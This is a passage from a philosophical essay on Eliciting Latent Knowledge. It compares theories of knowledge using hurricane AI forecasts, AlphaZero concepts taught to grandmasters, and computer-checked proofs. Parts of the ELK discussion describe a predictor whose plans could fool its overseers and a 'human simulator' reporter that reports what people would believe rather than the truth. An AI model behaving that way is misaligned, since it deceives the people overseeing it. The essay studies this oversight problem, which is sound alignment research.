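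The objection is about the effort needed to acquire knowledge. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that improve its forecasts, and nobody has to understand the steps. Scientists change their minds because of observations and arguments they can follow. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Science may take less effort for some kinds of knowledge, and training for others. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might well take much more effort to train.

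Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and bringing human understanding up to the same level takes 1,000. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor. With 110 units in total, the overseers would still understand far less than the predictor when the vault went into use, and a plan that relied on the knowledge they lacked would fool them.

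This is a good argument that human inquiry could lag behind a predictor, but not that it would reach a different conclusion. Ten times the computation might be too much for the vault's owners, but Peirce set no limit on how long inquiry could last or who could join it. So the argument does not refute the ideal-consensus account. It is more of a problem for the actual-community account, because the community that lags behind is the one that has to decide what to do about the vault.

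Perhaps the overseers could use a search procedure to find the changes to their beliefs that would lead to the best predictions. Ontology mismatch could defeat this plan, because the overseers might end up with excellent forecasts but still be unable to answer their original question.

Overseers might still come to understand the predictor, because understanding a discovery is often easier than making it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program and let us watch it run. Working out the program's rules from the inside might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the program in front of us, we could look for the parts that correspond to everyday things, and the right correspondence might "click into place" within a few years.

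Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope. They want to explain how people would recognise the right translation for any predictor, but they cannot yet do so. The sense that everything fits is not enough, because Putnam's permuted interpretations also fit everything.

*ELK Thought Dump* considers a reporter that gives whatever answer people would reach if they studied a record of the predictor's computation and reasoned about it perfectly. If another reporter were better and these people could come to see that, they would already have taken its advice. If they would never come to prefer it, they could never rationally trust it. Demski admits that the proposal is a bit absurd, since it asks people to solve the problem themselves. But it shows where two views of truth disagree. Someone who defines truth by what humans would ideally agree on has to deny that a reporter could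 be more accurate if no amount of human thought would favour it. A correspondence theorist can say that such a reporter might be more accurate, even though people would be unable to benefit from it.

### Forecasting hurricanes

In weather forecasting, trained AI models have overtaken older methods. Traditional models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. AI models learn from decades of past weather how quantities such as pressure, wind and temperature vary together. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, said in KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) that AI models find patterns "a person could not extract on their own". Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement it equates with about a decade of progress in meteorology.

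Nobody can yet fully explain the model's forecasts. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says researchers are still working on ways to show forecasters why an AI model gave a particular answer. But people can test a forecast without explaining it. After each season, the Center compares the forecasts with its best reconstruction of each storm's path.

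The table gives average errors in nautical miles for 2025, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The baseline is a simple method that uses the storm's current motion and the history of earlier storms, but not the present state of the atmosphere.

| Region and lead time | Baseline | Official forecast | DeepMind's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, three days | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 |
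| Atlantic, five days | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, three days | 230.9 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, five days | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The Center measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the official forecast's skill was (293.5 − 81.4) / 293.5, or about 72 per cent, and the model's was about 77 per cent. At five days, the official forecast had slightly more skill in the Atlantic, but the model had much more in the eastern Pacific.

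The model did even better in 2026. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), its five-day errors in predicting storms' paths up to 6 September were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. The two predicted storms' strength about equally well, and a method that combines several models and corrects their usual errors beat both. The figures for storms' paths cover the Atlantic and the Pacific together, and 2026 was a busy year in the Pacific. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms over the whole season and the Atlantic only 10, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*. Some of the model's larger lead may therefore come from where the storms were.

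The Center's forecasters also consult the model before they issue the official forecast, so the comparison is not simply between people and a machine. They then avoid sudden changes, even if this makes the forecast somewhat less accurate, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that shifts sharply every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path swung back and forth. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. So the 30 per cent partly reflects a choice to keep the forecast steady, and not only what forecasters don't know.

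Training did not replace science either. Dan Brown, who heads the Center's forecasting operations, points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that physics-based models provided the foundation for training the AI models. DeepMind's model needed few resources to learn partly because other people had already done resource-intensive work. This is a reason to be careful about using the model as evidence that training alone could outpace science.

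A forecast of a storm's exact position five days ahead is almost always wrong, so neither the model nor the forecasters can know that position. But some less precise forecasts come true. In October 2025, the model predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly before it struck Jamaica. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that this made the Center's forecasters unusually confident about three days ahead. On the correspondence account, if the model's forecast counts as a belief and its method is reliable enough, the model knew that Melissa would strengthen. Forecasters who relied on the model's record could know this too, although they could not explain the forecast. Even an internalist about justification could agree, because the forecasters had that record as evidence.

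The verdict is the same on the ideal-consensus account, because everyone could see what Melissa did, and inquirers could come to endorse the model's method after further testing even if nobody ever explained it. A contextualist might hold that a captain choosing between two safe routes can truly say the model knew, while an official deciding whether to evacuate a city may need a stricter standard. On an interest-relative account, the official might lack knowledge that the model had, because only the official had anything to lose.

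On the actual-community account, the model has gained some standing. The Center tested it, began using it in 2025, and in 2026 added it to some of the combined forecasts that its staff consult. But the official forecast still has more authority. Suppose the Center officially forecasts that a storm will stay at sea, while the model correctly predicts that it will come ashore. Kusch would apparently have to say that, until the community changes its mind, the forecasters know the storm will stay at sea. This fits badly with the Center's practice of publishing a report every year on how far its official forecasts were from where the storms went.

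All of this testing depends on storms arriving where people can observe them. The overseers could test the predictor's video forecasts the same way, and it would do well in all three of our test cases, but they couldn't learn from its score where the diamond was.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Forecasters can use a hurricane model's output without learning what the model has learned. Chess provides a test of whether people can learn what a program has learned. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became much stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without training on human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found many familiar human concepts in the program's internal states. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) describes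 an attempt to find concepts that people did not already have and teach them to grandmasters.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along the line it chose, z⁺, and along weaker lines it rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v in the space of activations such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. The product v · z measures how strongly the activations point in the direction v, so a concept of this kind is something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of than the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the directions that met the condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours simple concepts. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because they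 wanted concepts that it had learned near the end of its training.

They then filtered the candidates in two ways. To find out whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If the concept was teachable, this training should help more than training on random positions. To find out whether a concept was new, they reconstructed it from the activations that arise in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those that arise in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. The first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive.

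The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. The table shows how many puzzles each player solved but doesn't name them.

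| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together they solved 13 puzzles before and 24 afterwards, out of about 50 each time. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. In AlphaZero's solution, the bishop first goes two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still have the better position, even though the extra bishop move looks like a waste of time. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what White gained from the advanced pawn.

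The study is small, and no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call their result a proof of concept. They also counted an answer as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who had learned to guess AlphaZero's moves could score as well as one who understood why they were good, much as a human simulator can do as well in training as a direct translator. The players' comments suggest they understood at least some of the ideas. AlphaZero is also so much stronger than the players that its choice is good evidence of which move is best.

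The results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. That version presumably had more in common with the later one than a grandmaster does. But many of the discarded concepts may have been familiar ideas, or patterns that applied to only one position.

Still, the study gives some support to the hope that people might recognize the right translation when they see it. The grandmasters could appreciate good ideas they had failed to find, and they learned these ideas from examples without having names for them. But they shared a board, pieces and rules with AlphaZero, and could follow even an unnatural plan move by move. The new concepts also seem to have combined ideas that players already knew separately. In the no-counterpart case, the overseers might find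 no familiar ideas of this kind inside the predictor.

On the correspondence account, AlphaZero could know that the bishop move was better before any human did, if its internal state counts as a belief. A grandmaster who then grasped the reason came to know it too. The ideal-consensus account allows the same conclusion, because good players could come to accept the move after enough analysis. Contextualists can also agree, though a player in a world championship match might need to analyse the move more deeply than a student in a friendly game before they could truly say they know it is best.

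The actual-community account gives a more complicated result. Players already consult chess programs about which move is best, so a strong program may have standing on that question before they hear its answer. But the concept behind the move had no standing in any human community until someone could recognise it. On Kusch's account, AlphaZero could therefore know that the move was good without knowing anything about the concept that led it to choose the move. That is hard to believe, since the concept was part of what made the program so good at chess.

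### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can accept a machine's discovery without first learning to think as the machine does, because a computer can check a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

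The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community gave its length as 17 million lines and certified it as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that his own computer checks confirmed both versions. At five seconds a line for eight hours a day, reading the long version would take about eight years and the short one about two weeks, and understanding either would presumably take longer.

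The checker is not an inquirer in Peirce's sense, because it has no doubts to settle, and running it a thousand times would add little. It is more like the telescope Galle used to find Neptune. But the people who ran the checks are inquirers, and they agreed on the result without having to trust either Alpöge or Claude. So the certificate does record agreement among inquirers.

That agreement still depends on human judgement about what the proof proves. A checker can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone has to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It helps that the statement is far shorter than the proof. The overseers need the same kind of translation for "the diamond is gone", but it is much easier in mathematics because people wrote the formal language themselves.

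Mathematicians can agree that a theorem is true without understanding why. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that this is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. They argued that AI companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

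This doesn't stop the Riemann hypothesis from counting as knowledge, since none of the accounts requires everyone who knows a theorem to understand its proof. People relied on theorems they couldn't prove long before there were computers. But Tao and his co-signatories care about understanding, which these accounts mostly leave out. If they are right that understanding is the goal, inquirers can take in a machine's result quickly and still have most of their work to do. The shorter proof may help, but a short proof can still explain little.

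In another case, a computer checked a result that mathematicians already agreed on. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, and the proof classifying them runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The company reported that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, wrote it in 24 days, and that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

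On Kusch's account, mathematicians knew the classification before anyone found those errors, because their community had accepted it. On the correspondence account, the classification was true all along, but whether they knew it depends on how much the errors mattered. If the whole proof had rested on a bad step that happened to lead to a true conclusion, their position would have been much like Smith's in Gettier's example. Since most of the errors were minor, they probably did know. A defender of the ideal-consensus account can say the same, because further inquiry repaired the argument and kept its conclusion. By Longino's standards, the formalisation was useful criticism because it forced people to examine steps that a reader who shared the assumptions behind the proof might have passed over.

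The accounts also differ slightly about the Riemann hypothesis. On the correspondence account, Alpöge could know that it was true as soon as he had a sound proof and good reason to trust it, and so could Claude, if it has beliefs. On the ideal-consensus account, they could also know before anyone else agreed, since further inquiry would endorse their grounds. For Kusch, the hypothesis became knowledge when the community accepted it, probably when the Lean community certified the proof, roughly as a couple becomes married when they are pronounced married.

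Contextualists would usually say that the certificate meets the standard for using the hypothesis in further work. Lewis's definition has the stranger consequence that everyone already knew the Riemann hypothesis. It requires a person's evidence to eliminate the possibilities in which a claim is false, and for a theorem there are none. A contextualist who considers whether a person's method is reliable can avoid this result, because guessing is not reliable.

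Mathematics suits human inquiry unusually well because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. The overseers have no such checker for the claim that the diamond is gone, though in the swapped-diamond case a jeweller would be almost as good. In the unknown-physics case, nobody can inspect the pedestal, but physicists might study the same kind of transistor in a laboratory. If a direct translator answered enough questions about what was happening to the vault's transistors, the physicists might reproduce the effect and learn why the instruments were wrong. A human simulator could not help them do this, because it would report only what people already believed about transistors.
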